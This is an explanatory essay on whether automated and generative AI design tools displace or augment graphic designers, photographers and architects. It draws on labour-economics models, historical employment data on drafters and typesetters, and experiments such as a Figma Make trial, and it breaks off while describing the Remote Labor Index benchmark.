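# Do automated design tools displace or augment designers? Effects on the work of graphic designers, photographers and architects

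## What it means for a design tool to displace or augment work

Automated design tools are programs that do part of the work of making an image, a page layout or a building design. Some follow fixed rules, such as software that updates every drawing of a house when an architect moves a wall. Others use generative AI to produce new images, text, layouts or models from a prompt or an example. Clients have long paid graphic designers, photographers and architects for such work, so the spread of generative AI since 2022 has raised the question of what happens to their jobs.

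A design tool displaces work when demand for human work falls because the tool, or a client using it, does the task instead. It augments work when it raises what a worker can produce while the worker stays necessary to the result. One can observe augmentation in a single worker, but displacement depends on how much work the whole market buys. Both can happen at once, because a market can buy less work from people who have each become faster.

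### What the three professions do and how they earn

Graphic designers, photographers and architects all do both production and conceptual work. Production work means carrying out a settled design, through tasks such as retouching, resizing, drafting, rendering and making layout variants. Conceptual work means deciding what to make and why, which includes interpreting the brief, setting the direction, choosing among options and answering to the client.

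Producing layouts and files is about as important in graphic designers' work as deciding what to produce. O*NET OnLine's *Graphic Designers*, an entry in the US government's database of occupations, lists 19 tasks with importance scores out of 100. Among the production tasks, keying information into a computer to create layouts has the top score, 93, and preparing files for the printer scores 86. Creating designs and concepts scores 88, conferring with clients 82 and researching the audience 81. Some tasks combine the two kinds of work. A designer who settles the size and arrangement of type and pictures (90) is deciding and executing at the same time. The scores measure importance rather than hours, so they cannot show what share of a designer's week a tool might take over.

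Many graphic designers earn a salary. Truity's *Graphic Designer*, a careers page that reprints official US figures, lists 2021 median pay as $58,610 in specialised design firms and $39,090 in printing, with advertising and publishing in between. Self-employed designers compete with one another for contracts.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Photographers*, counted 151,200 photography jobs in 2024, 66 per cent of them self-employed. Going by the task list in O*NET OnLine's *Photographers*, the conceptual part of the work includes agreeing a project's goals with the client, planning the composition and choosing the best frames. Lighting, exposure, retouching and resizing are production. Much of this production requires the photographer to be there, as at a wedding, and a news photographer may decide on a picture and take it in the same second.

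Photographers typically charge by the day for commissioned work. London Freelance Branch's *Day/base rates*, part of a British union guide for freelances, advises that the day should cover travel, processing and delivery, and that a half day should cost at least 60 per cent of the full rate. The fee also buys a licence to use the pictures in stated ways. According to the British Copyright Council's *Rights and Interests of Photographers* (2022), most professional photographers work on commission with licensing terms attached, while picture libraries and agencies sell licences under several models. A photographer who licenses existing pictures through a stock agency therefore earns money without working new hours.

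Most architects are employees of firms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Architects* puts self-employment at 10 per cent of 123,600 jobs in 2024. Architects meet clients, set requirements, estimate costs, prepare drawings and specifications, and visit the site during construction. Interns, who generally train for three years before the licensing exam, help to prepare drawings and models. Licensed architects edit and finalise the documents, then take responsibility for them by signing and sealing them.

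Architecture firms charge a percentage of the construction cost, a lump sum or a fee based on time, according to *How do architects calculate their fees?* by the Royal Institute of British Architects. Firms that invoice by stage usually take 35 per cent of the fee for the work up to planning, which includes feasibility studies, concept design and the planning application. They take another 35 per cent for technical design and the last 30 per cent during construction. An architect who gives up the later stages to software or to somebody else therefore gives up most of the fee.

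Payment arrangements determine who gains first when a tool saves time. The employer gains under a salary. The client gains under a time charge and the architect under a lump sum, which matches how RIBA assigns the risk of overruns. A percentage fee depends on the cost of the building, so faster drafting does not change it until clients start to bargain. A photographer's day rate stays the same as long as the job still fills the day. Licence income does not depend on hours, so a tool can reduce it only by giving buyers an alternative picture.

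### What current tools do

Image generators make pictures from a written description. Two early ones, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, came out in 2022. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, describe them as models trained on millions of images to respond to prompts in ordinary language. Related editing tools alter part of an existing photograph. The user marks an area, and the software removes an object, replaces a background or extends the scene beyond the frame. Prompt-to-design software produces a whole poster, web page or set of advertisements as an editable layout and can adapt it to other sizes. In architecture, layout programs generate building volumes and floor plans from a site boundary and a list of constraints, and rendering programs turn a sketch or a bare digital model into a near-photographic image.

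Most of the work that automated design tools do is production work. The line between production and conceptual work is less clear when a client has not yet decided what to ask for, because a program that offers twenty directions in a minute is then helping to develop the concept. Someone still has to choose a direction and take responsibility for it.

### Tasks lost, demand gained and new tasks

Economists usually analyse such tools by splitting a job into tasks. In the model of Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, the tasks needed to make a product lie along a line running from N − 1 to N, ordered so that people have the greatest advantage at the top end. Machines do everything up to a point I, and people do the rest. Automation moves I upward. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share of the value produced is just N − I, and the total paid to workers follows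 from it:

wage bill = value added × labour share

Automation affects the wage bill in two opposing ways. Workers lose the newly automated tasks, which lowers labour's share of value added. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. But the product also costs less to make, so output grows, which raises demand for people in the tasks that machines still cannot do. This is the productivity effect. If labour's share falls from 0.6 to 0.5, value added must rise by 20 per cent to keep the wage bill unchanged, and the model does not guarantee that it will.

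A very good tool may threaten employment less than a mediocre one, because the productivity effect grows with the money saved. Acemoglu and Restrepo call tools "so-so technologies" when they are just good enough to replace a worker but not good enough to cut costs by much, such as automated customer service. An example in design would be a café that generates a passable picture for its menu instead of paying a student a small sum to make one. The student loses the job, and the café saves too little to commission much more work.

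New tasks, by contrast, raise N, give people work that did not exist before and, in the model, always increase demand for labour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suggests that efficiency gains from building software and AI will let architects take on new roles and responsibilities, but it does not measure this effect. For the US economy as a whole, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement reduced labour demand by 0.48 per cent a year, while new tasks increased it by 0.47 per cent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70 per cent a year, and new tasks offset only half of that, adding 0.35 per cent.

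Those estimates apply only loosely to the design trades. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer them from changes in each industry's labour share that wages and capital costs cannot explain, without observing any task directly. Their wage bill also excludes self-employment income, which is how most photographers earn their living. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) note that lower prices can raise employment when buyers respond by purchasing much more, either in the same sector or in others. If a retailer saves on product photography and spends the money on delivery vans, for example, it adds to employment outside photography.

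### Expert and inexpert tasks

The task model explains the total paid to workers, but not how a change in that total divides between the number of jobs and the pay in each. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that the effects on pay and employment depend on which tasks the machine takes over. If it removes the simple parts of a job, the remaining work is harder on average and fewer people qualify for it, so pay rises while employment falls. If it removes the difficult parts, more people can do what is left, so employment grows and pay drops.

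Their leading example compares two office jobs that computers changed heavily between 1980 and 2018. Software took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with problem-solving. The clerks' real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Software also took over calculations and record-keeping from stock and inventory clerks, leaving them with counting and shelving. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million. The same economists report in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) that, across 303 occupations, a one-standard-deviation rise in the expertise a job required was associated with 18 per cent higher wages.

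The same task can be routine for one worker and expert work for another. Proofreading is a chore for a professor but a skill for an editorial assistant. Cutting a product out of its background is a chore for an art director but may be the main skill a junior production artist can sell. A tool that does it instantly should raise the value of the director's work and lower the value of the junior's, even if they work in the same studio.

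Deskilling is the loss of skill, or of the market value of skill, when a tool takes over the tasks in which people learned and used it. In this argument, skill loses market value when a machine takes over the expert tasks. Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers in an MIT Sloan article. Satellite navigation removed the market value of their knowledge of the streets, wages fell, and there were many more drivers. The model explains little about the loss of skill itself, because it takes each worker's expertise as given. But design careers depend on learning at work. The intern who drafts for three years is learning to be the architect who signs the drawings, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Graphic designers* describes a similar path from internships up to chief designer or art director. If software does the drafting, juniors may never learn what the seniors know, though it would take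 evidence to show whether this is happening.

It is uncertain how well the theory applies to design, for two reasons. First, Autor and Thompson assume that the tasks in an occupation are bundled, so that whoever does the remaining work must belong to that occupation. But designers' clients can write the prompt themselves and choose among the results. Second, the theory measures expertise by the vocabulary of job descriptions, treating rare, field-specific words as signs of an expert task. Conceptual design work tends to be described in plain words, so "confer with clients" would probably score low, however much a good designer earns by doing it well.

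### A worked example

A tool can help each designer and still shrink the work available to designers, as in this example with invented numbers. A project takes 40 hours, with 24 spent on production and 16 on conceptual work. A tool halves the production time to 12 hours, which cuts the project to 28 hours, a fall of 30 per cent. The designer can now finish 43 per cent more projects in the same working year, so by any ordinary standard the tool has augmented the designer.

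Now let the price fall in step with the hours, to 0.7 of its old level, so that designers earn the same per hour as before. How many more projects clients buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, written e, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If e stays constant along the way, the number of projects becomes 0.7^(−e) times the old number. Each takes 0.7 of the old hours. Total hours of design work are therefore

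0.7 × 0.7^(−e) = 0.7^(1−e)

times the old total. The table gives the results as multiples of the level before the tool arrived.

| Case | Projects | Total hours | Production hours | Conceptual hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| e = 1 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.43 |
| e = 1.5 | 1.71 | 1.20 | 0.85 | 1.71 |
| e = 1.5, and a quarter of clients make the work themselves | 1.28 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.28 |

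When demand responds weakly, the group loses 16 per cent of its hours. At an elasticity of one, the extra projects cancel the time saved, and above one, total hours grow. The last row accounts for clients who buy the tool and do the work themselves, which the price mechanism leaves out. At e = 1.5, losing a quarter of demand this way turns a gain of 20 per cent into a loss of 10 per cent, and losing about one client in six is enough to cancel the gain. The same tool can therefore augment individual designers while displacing designers as a group, so a designer who reports working faster and one who reports having no work may both be describing its effects correctly.

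Conceptual hours rise in every row, but this is not evidence that value is moving from production to concepts, because the example assumes that the tool affects only production. If software also shortened the search for a direction, the figures in the last column would shrink too.

The price assumption also matters. Designers on lump-sum fees could at first keep the old price and earn 43 per cent more for each hour worked. Clients would then have no reason to buy more, and total hours would fall to 0.7 of their old level unless designers found other work to fill them. Competition would probably push the price down eventually, though it is unclear how quickly. Autor and Thompson's results depend on a similar assumption, that the elasticity of demand is above one. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because the market needed no more bookkeeping.

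### What the evidence has to measure

Researchers would have to replace each assumption in the example with evidence. They need to know how many hours a tool saves on a real project, after accounting for the time spent checking and correcting its output, and how much of the saving reaches the client as a lower price. They also need to know how demand responds to that price, what share of clients stop hiring anyone, what new tasks appear, if any, and the pay and seniority of the people who do the remaining work. A controlled experiment can measure the hours saved but not the elasticity of demand, because its participants are not customers deciding whether to order another brochure.

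Forecasts often rely on exposure instead, an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Exposure does not measure jobs lost. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the usual measures assess whether a task can feasibly be automated but leave out the economic, legal and social conditions that determine whether and how quickly people adopt the tool. The two kinds of clerk are another reason for caution, because both jobs were full of routine tasks that computers could take over, yet they had opposite outcomes.

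Self-service by clients is the hardest quantity to observe, since a commission that nobody offers leaves no record. Researchers therefore look for it indirectly, often by difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. Hui and colleagues use it to compare freelancers who sell design, image and art services on Upwork, an online marketplace, with those in less affected occupations, before and after the release of image generators in 2022. If, say, design jobs fell by 8 per cent and the comparison jobs by 5, the estimated effect of the generators would be a fall of three percentage points. This estimate is valid only if jobs in both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. If the tools also took work from the comparison group, the estimate will be too small. Because the data cover only Upwork, researchers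 cannot distinguish a designer who left to work directly for a client from one whose clients no longer needed a designer.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics excludes the self-employed from its wage figures, so its 2024 median of $20.44 an hour for photographers covers only the minority who had an employer.

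## What earlier tools did to drafters, typesetters and photographers

Computer-aided design (CAD), desktop publishing, digital cameras and online stock libraries are old enough for their effects to appear in decades of employment records. CAD is software for making technical drawings, and desktop publishing let people set type and arrange pages on an ordinary computer. Digital cameras changed how photographers make pictures, while stock libraries, which license existing photographs, changed how clients obtain them. People often cite this history as a reason for optimism about generative AI, because the number of designers grew while these tools spread.

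### Drafters and computer-aided design

Drafters turn the sketches and specifications of architects and engineers into technical drawings. They once did this by hand, and a design change could mean redrawing a whole sheet. CAD stores the drawing, so a drafter can revise it or produce a variant without starting again.

Offices took more than fifteen years to switch to CAD. Mark's review of US government studies, *Technological change and employment* (1987), listed CAD among the technologies then spreading through industry. In 1992 drafters still worked at either drawing boards or computer terminals, according to an official caption reproduced in World History Encyclopedia's *Drafter Using CAD, 1992* (2025). By 2004 the Department of Labor described CAD use as nearly universal.

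Over the same decades, the number of architects rose steeply, while the number of drafters peaked and then fell. The table combines Census Bureau figures for 1960 and 1970 with household survey figures for 1983 and 2002. The two sources classify occupations differently, so the change between 1970 and 1983 is approximate.

| Year | Drafters | Architects | Drafters per architect |
|---|---|---|---|
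| 1960 | 219,000 | 38,000 | 5.8 |
| 1970 | 294,000 | 57,000 | 5.2 |
| 1983 | 273,000 | 103,000 | 2.7 |
| 2002 | 247,000 | 197,000 | 1.3 |

Between 1983 and 2002 the number of drafters fell by 10 per cent and the number of architects rose by 91 per cent. This fits the idea that architects took over drafting, but the ratio of drafters to architects had already halved by 1983, before CAD could have reached most architects' offices. Changes in classification or some other cause must explain much of that earlier fall. The ratio is also only a rough guide to what happened in architecture, because many drafters work for engineers and manufacturers.

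Drafting probably moved into the architect's job because CAD made it quicker to change a drawing than to explain the change to a drafter. An architect who wanted to move a staircase used to mark up a print and hand it to a drafter. With the plan on screen, the architect can move the staircase and see at once whether it fits. Building information modelling (BIM), in which architects and engineers share a three-dimensional model of the building, takes this further. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Drafters*, CAD and BIM allow architects and engineers to do many tasks that drafters used to do.

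Some drafters gained from the change. The Department of Labor reported in 2004 that drafters were increasingly doing work previously done by architects and engineers, and it expected CAD to limit demand mainly for less skilled drafters. But few displaced drafters could have moved straight into the new architecture jobs, because drafters typically trained for about two years after school and architects needed a further degree. These counts don't track individual drafters, so they don't show how many retrained and how many left the field.

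The building cycle makes the later figures hard to interpret. A separate official series, based mainly on employers' reports, put drafters' jobs at 216,000 in 2002. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2008) reported 253,000 in 2006, near the top of the building boom. The number then fell to 205,100 in 2010 and 180,200 in 2025. About two-thirds of the fall since 2006 came in four years that included a severe construction slump, long after most drafters had switched to CAD. Even the rise from 2002 to 2006 is uncertain, because FRED's *Employed full time*, a household survey series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows full-time drafters falling from 206,000 to 154,000 over the same period.

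Architectural and civil drafters held about half of the 216,000 drafting jobs in 2002, or roughly 108,000, and still held 104,100 in 2025. Jobs for mechanical drafters, who draw machinery, fell from about a third of the total, or 72,000, to 42,100. Most of the loss was therefore outside building design. Offshoring may have contributed, since a factory that moves abroad can take its drafting with it and drawings are easy to send as files. The job counts do not separate drafting sent overseas from drafting taken over by engineers.

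### Typesetters and desktop publishing

Before desktop publishing, a graphic designer drew a page layout and sent it to typesetters and compositors, who set the text and pasted up the page. The designer marked corrections and sent it back. Bessen (2016), an economist who developed desktop publishing software in the 1980s, explains in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* that the software let designers make those corrections themselves on screen, so it became worthwhile for them to compose the whole page. Employment of typesetters fell, while that of graphic designers rose.

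Typesetting had been shrinking for years by then. The Census Bureau counted 193,000 compositors and typesetters in 1960 and 163,000 in 1970. In April 1987, Mark reported that electronic composition had replaced long-standing craft skills and that employment in the trade had fallen sharply. Desktop publishing programs had been on sale for only a few years, so most of that decline must have come from earlier computer systems in the printing industry.

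The later decline was even steeper. *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, an official US survey, put the number of prepress workers at 89,370, including those who did typesetting, paste-up and other preparation for the printing press. The figure was 72,050 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*, and 28,010 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics count for May 2020. The definition changed in between, so the comparison is rough, but the figures imply a loss of nearly half the jobs every ten years. Such a steep decline is unusual. A Bureau of Labor Statistics study of 669 occupations found that only about 12 per cent shrank by 30 per cent or more per decade between 1999 and 2018.

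Desktop publishing was only one reason for the job losses. *Printing*, an official guide to the industry, lists computerisation, imports of printed goods and the growth of the internet as separate causes of falling employment. US weekday newspaper circulation dropped from 62 million in 1990 to 40 million in 2014, according to the Oregon Employment Department's *Technology Reduces Employment in the Printing Industry*. A typesetter could lose work because a designer had taken over the typesetting or because the publication had closed, and job counts don't distinguish between the two.

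Print shop customers, like graphic designers, took over typesetting work as they began to lay out their own pages. *As the Ink Fades* (Neuschatz, 2017), an interview with a former typesetter and union shop steward, describes how printing moved from the type shop to office workers' desks while the typographers' union lost power. In Melbourne, the newspaper *The Age* employed many women in its classified advertising room once new typesetting technology arrived in the 1980s. The compositors' trade disappeared there by the middle or end of the decade, according to the Old Treasury Building, a local museum.

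Desktop publishing also became a separate occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put desktop publishers' median pay at $47,560 in May 2020, compared with $41,410 for the remaining prepress workers. In Boston University's *Automation Doesn’t Mean Automatic Unemployment* (2020), Bessen recalls that many typesetters learned computer skills and became desktop publishers, but he gives no figures. In an article for the IMF (2015), he stressed that the new jobs required new skills.

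Interviews from 1995 suggest that a worker's chances depended heavily on the employer. Lewis (1997), in *Impact of Technology on Work and Jobs in the Printing Industry*, interviewed 48 people, mostly at six printing firms in the American Midwest. The firms were replacing film strippers, who assembled pages from photographic negatives on a light table, with workers using computers. One unionised firm with 700 employees retrained its strippers in order of seniority, because a manager did not want to leave 55-year-olds without work. One stripper compared the change to "jumping off a cliff into a fog" and described six months of headaches and bad sleep. Another found the new work a daily challenge and enjoyed it.

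A second unionised firm, with 105 employees, fired many of its strippers and hired people who already knew the software. One stripper who remained was taking classes in page layout, but expected to "go down to the bottom of the heap" because his years of training would count for little. A third firm, founded in 1990, mostly hired young people, many of them college-educated. Six firms are too few to say how common each outcome was.

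Mark had drawn a more reassuring conclusion from studies across many industries, which found that firms introducing new technology more often transferred workers than laid them off. But the government researchers who did those studies relied largely on visiting leading firms and talking to their managers, workers and unions. That method would tend to miss a typesetting shop that closed because its customers had bought computers.

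### Photographers, digital cameras and stock libraries

Digital cameras removed film, developing and much of the printing from photography. Photographers could check a picture immediately and retouch it on a computer. Processing laboratories had done much of the lost work, so much of the displacement affected their workers rather than photographers. Cheaper cameras also let amateurs and clients take pictures good enough for many uses.

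Photo agencies had licensed existing pictures for decades, but online stock libraries made searching for them much faster. Sites such as iStockphoto, launched in 2000, sold pictures by amateurs and professionals for as little as a dollar. Clients who downloaded these pictures still depended on photographers' work, but a single picture could serve thousands of clients, each of whom might otherwise have commissioned a new one.

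Employment figures show no clear break when these tools arrived. The Census Bureau counted 53,000 photographers in 1960 and 67,000 in 1970. Household survey estimates rose from 113,000 in 1983 to 178,000 in 2002, an increase of 58 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for professional occupations as a whole. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used a different method for its lower 2024 count, so the difference does not measure jobs lost.

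Figures for single years are even less reliable. The National Endowment for the Arts reported that the number of photographers in the labour force fell by 20,000, or 11.5 per cent, in 2000. That would leave about 154,000, yet the household survey found 178,000 in work two years later. Depending on which years are compared, digital cameras could appear to have sharply reduced or sharply increased the number of photographers.

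A raw trend like this cannot show the effect of digital cameras or stock libraries, because it does not show how many photographers there would have been without them. The number of photographers is also a poor measure of the effect of stock libraries. It still includes a photographer who has lost most of her licence income but shoots weddings, and it leaves out an office worker who sells holiday pictures online. Licence prices and earnings could therefore have fallen a long way with little change in the number of people calling themselves photographers.

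### What the precedents imply for generative AI

A common argument is that designers will survive generative AI because they survived CAD and desktop publishing. Bessen provides some of the best evidence for this view. He distinguishes partial automation, in which machines take over some of an occupation's tasks, from complete automation, in which they take over all of them. Partial automation need not reduce employment, because demand can grow. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation.

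In his figures for the period since 1980, an average level of computer use in an occupation was associated with employment growth about 1.7 percentage points faster each year. But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in the same industry used computers more, which reduced the net association to 0.45 points. These are correlations, and growth may have led occupations to buy more computers. Still, both findings match what happened in design, where architects and graphic designers used the new software and grew in number while drafters and typesetters lost work to them.

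The claim that designers survived is therefore selective, because it covers the occupations that received the work and leaves out the ones that lost it. Typesetters were part of the same production process, and the survival of graphic design was not evidence that typesetting would last.

An occupation's survival is also weak evidence of how its workers fared, because it can keep its size by hiring graduates who know the new tool while older workers leave. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement*, matched patents from 1850 to 2010 with descriptions of what each occupation does, and found that innovation was largely associated with lower wages and employment for workers already in the related occupations. The finding is not specific to design, but it fits the case of the stripper who expected to start again at the bottom.

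How much hardship a new tool causes depends partly on how fast it spreads. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) point out that labour markets have usually changed gradually, even after sudden breakthroughs. Agriculture's share of US employment fell by 20 per cent per decade between 1880 and 1970. Slow decline lets an occupation shrink through retirement. If 3 per cent of its members retire each year and nobody replaces them, it loses 14 per cent of its workforce in five years and 46 per cent in twenty. A tool that spread as slowly as CAD would allow that kind of adjustment, but one that spread in five years would force more people out in mid-career.

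Image generators also differ from CAD in that they make the image rather than speed up the person making it. CAD is of little use to someone who does not know what a construction drawing must contain, whereas an image generator gives a finished picture to a person who cannot draw. Bessen acknowledged in 2016 that artificial intelligence might one day automate whole jobs, but he expected this to happen to few occupations in the near future. The difference from earlier tools is one of degree, however, because stock libraries already supplied finished pictures to clients who would otherwise have hired a photographer, and desktop publishing already let some customers do without a designer.

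A better guide may be to ask who can use the tool to avoid hiring whom. Graphic designers stood between the client and the typesetter, so when software made typesetting easy, designers took over the work. Image generators can move work from designers to clients, which would put designers in the position typesetters once held. That will not happen where clients still want someone else to do the conceptual work. Designers may also take over work from the illustrators and photographers they used to commission. For example, an art director at an advertising agency can use an image generator instead of hiring a photographer, though the agency's client can also use one to avoid hiring the agency.

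## Experiments with designers and tests of AI on design tasks

A client can do without a designer if someone with no design training can produce usable work with the software, or if the software can finish the job alone. Researchers have tested the first by giving the same tool to people with different amounts of training. They have tested the second by giving AI systems real commissions and asking people whether a client would accept the results.

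### Designers and product managers using Figma Make

Figma sells software for laying out the screens of apps and websites. Its tool Figma Make edits or creates layouts from written prompts. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Figma ran on this tool. The trial compared 50 product designers, who design such screens, with 50 product managers, who oversee what a product does and normally work alongside designers. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use Figma Make, and the other half edited by hand.

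All participants attempted the same three changes to a social media app: switching a screen to dark mode, adding a "Help and Support" item to a settings menu, and creating a comment panel that opens when the user clicks an icon. They received an editable starting screen and a picture of the finished one. An outside research firm supervised the sessions, and its moderators stopped timing when the design matched the picture. Participants using Figma Make sent about three prompts for each of the simpler tasks and five for the comment panel, and they could correct the output by hand.

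The table gives the estimated effect of having the tool. Times are in minutes and seconds, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 per cent level.

| Effect of access to Figma Make | Designers | Product managers |
|---|---|---|
| Time on dark mode | 1:21 longer | 3:13 shorter |
| Time on menu item | 1:10 shorter | 4:34 shorter* |
| Time on comment panel | 7:41 shorter* | 15:00 shorter* |
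| Total time | 7:30 shorter* | 22:46 shorter* |
| Share who finished the comment panel | up 1.6 points | up 38.1 points* |

Among managers who finished, the tool cut total time by 35 per cent. It also raised the share of managers who completed the comment panel, the hardest task, by 38 percentage points. Overall, 56 per cent of managers completed the panel, which implies that roughly 37 per cent succeeded by hand and 75 per cent with the tool.

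The result for designers is much weaker. They saved about 17 per cent of total time, nearly all of it on the comment panel, with a p-value of 0.049, just under the conventional 0.05 limit. The margin of error runs from almost nothing to 15 minutes. Stewart and colleagues call this saving "marginally significant" in their results, but write in their discussion that they found no statistically significant reduction in designers' total time. In another model in the same paper, the saving is only three minutes, with a margin of error from about four minutes lost to ten gained. The tool probably did help designers build the comment panel, but any effect on the simpler edits was too small for a trial of this size to detect.

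The completion times exclude people who failed a task, which may bias the comparison. The managers who finished the comment panel with the tool probably included some who would not have finished it by hand. If those people were slower than average, the estimate understates the time saved for managers. For designers, the estimate could be too high, because slightly fewer of them finished the two simpler tasks with the tool, though that difference may be chance.

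Figma had an interest in a good result, although it did publish the weak one for designers. It also chose a comparison that favoured Figma Make, because the control group had to edit by hand. About 69 per cent of the designers in the sample already used AI at work every day, so the trial cannot measure how much Figma Make adds to the tools that designers already have. However, the tool sometimes failed to render a design, and the time lost counted against it. Nobody independent judged the quality of the work beyond checking that it matched the picture.

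That picture showed participants what the finished screen should look like, so they had only production work to do. The managers carried out the design much better with the tool than without it, but the trial did not test whether they could have come up with the design. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out the ambiguity, feedback and changing requirements of professional projects.

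### Architecture concepts with an image generator

An experiment at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in the United States came closer to conceptual work. In spring 2024, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues asked 36 students to propose the overall shape of a research laboratory near the campus (*Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design*, 2026). The students came from a range of disciplines, and some had no formal architectural training, so everyone first attended an hour's tutorial on developing a building concept.

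Each student sketched a design on a drawing tablet for 30 minutes without outside help, then spent another 30 minutes revising it. Half of the students revised with DALL-E 3, an image generator, through ChatGPT. The others searched ArchDaily, an online library of real buildings that architecture students commonly consult for precedents. This is a fairer comparison than giving the control group nothing, because architects routinely look at existing buildings for ideas.

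Eight judges, four of them professors and four senior students, rated all 72 drawings on a five-point scale. The average rating in the image generator group rose from 2.82 to 2.90, while in the ArchDaily group it fell from 2.92 to 2.79. By difference-in-differences, the estimated benefit of the generator is

(2.90 − 2.82) − (2.79 − 2.92) = 0.21

or a fifth of a point. In standard deviations the estimate is 0.58, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.48 to 1.64. The students' reported mental workload did not differ significantly between the groups either.

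This null result is weak evidence that image generators make no difference, because the interval includes both a moderate loss and a very large gain. The judges also barely agreed with one another. Their averaged ratings scored 0.16 for the first drawings and 0.21 for the revisions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Their rubric covered clarity, detail and visual communication, so a clear drawing of a dull building could have outscored a muddled drawing of a good idea.

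The clearest difference was in the students' confidence. Xiao and colleagues measured general creative self-efficacy, or belief in one's own creative ability, with statements such as "I have a good imagination". Scores fell from 3.80 to 3.57 in the image generator group and rose from 3.54 to 3.74 in the ArchDaily group. The relative decline was 0.54 standard deviations, with an interval from −1.07 to −0.02. Xiao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the fall among students using the generator, but the rise in the other group was almost as large. Half an hour with a tool is also too short to show how a working architect's confidence would develop.

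The generator may have helped novices. Xiao and colleagues split the students at the median rating of their first drawings. In the lower half, students who used the generator produced better-rated revisions than those who used ArchDaily. In the upper half, the tool made no significant difference. Xiao and colleagues present the finding as exploratory, which seems right, because the interaction was only just significant (p = 0.046) and the split depended on ratings the judges disagreed about. Some students in the lower half may have been placed there because their judges were harsh, not because they were novices.

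### Artists and laypeople using the same generator

*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) tested whether professional artists do better with image generators than laypeople, as they should if training still matters. It compared 50 professional visual artists, who had worked in the field for 22 years on average, with 49 laypeople matched to them on education and on whether English was their first language. Nearly half of the artists had a doctorate, so these laypeople were probably better educated than most people who might order a poster.

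All participants wrote prompts of up to 30 words for Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, a fast image generator. In four trials they tried to copy a reference picture as closely as possible. In four more, with the opening words of the prompt fixed, they tried to make an image as different from the reference as possible. The generator returned four versions each time, and participants picked the one that best suited the goal.

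A computer model scored each image by its cosine similarity to the reference. The model converts each picture into a long list of numbers, and the lists point in nearly the same direction when pictures have similar content or style. Identical pictures score 1. In the copying task, artists' images scored 0.03 higher than laypeople's, with a typical artist scoring about 0.90. In the creative task, artists' images scored 0.02 lower, meaning they differed more from the reference. Both gaps were statistically significant but small. Whether someone was an artist explained about 3 per cent of the variation in the copying scores and 1 per cent in the creative ones.

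Artists were no better at picking the best of the four versions. The versions were usually very alike, as Eisenmann and colleagues point out, so there was little room to choose well or badly. The finding would be important if it held generally, since choosing among options is a large part of conceptual work. But an art director choosing a campaign image also considers the brand and the audience, which a similarity score doesn't measure.

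Eisenmann and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a language model released by OpenAI in 2024, write prompts for the same tasks. It matched the artists at copying and on average beat them at producing different images, though the best individual results in both tasks came from people. Its images varied less than the artists'. The artists' advantage carried over to a new medium under tight limits, but clients would have to notice that advantage before choosing to pay for it.

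### What follows if non-designers gain most

The evidence that AI narrows the gap between designers and other people comes mostly from the Figma trial. The novice gain among the architecture students is not robust enough to add much, and the experiment with artists did not measure how anyone performed without the tool. Still, the Figma trial involved experienced people doing realistic edits, and the difference between the two professions was large.

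In Autor and Thompson's terms, Figma Make automated an expert task, because building an interactive panel requires knowledge that most of the managers lacked. By their reasoning, more people should end up doing such work, for lower pay. The effect on a particular designer depends on how much of the job involves such tasks. Someone who mostly adapts existing screens is more exposed than someone who decides how a new product should work.

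Managers do not have to become as fast as designers to start doing design work themselves. In the model where designers saved three minutes, managers with the tool took about four and a half minutes longer than designers working by hand. But a manager who asks a designer for a change must explain it, wait for it and check it. If that takes more than four or five minutes of the manager's attention, it is easier for the manager to do the job alone. Architects with CAD probably took over drafting for the same reason.

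A company may still prefer to leave this work to designers, because managers' time may be worth more elsewhere and someone has to keep the screens consistent. Managers who can build prototypes may also propose more features, which would give designers more to review and finish. The trial therefore makes it more plausible that managers will do this work themselves, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

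### AI systems attempting whole commissions

A manager using Figma Make still directs the tool, but the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark developed by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI working without a person. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled its 240 projects, mostly by buying past work from freelancers on Upwork. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and include graphic design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis.

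Each project consists of the brief, the files needed to do the work, and a professional's finished product. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages, 28.9 hours and $633, are much higher because a few projects were very large. In one architecture project, the client supplies a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wants a clean dimensioned plan, furniture layout options, and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

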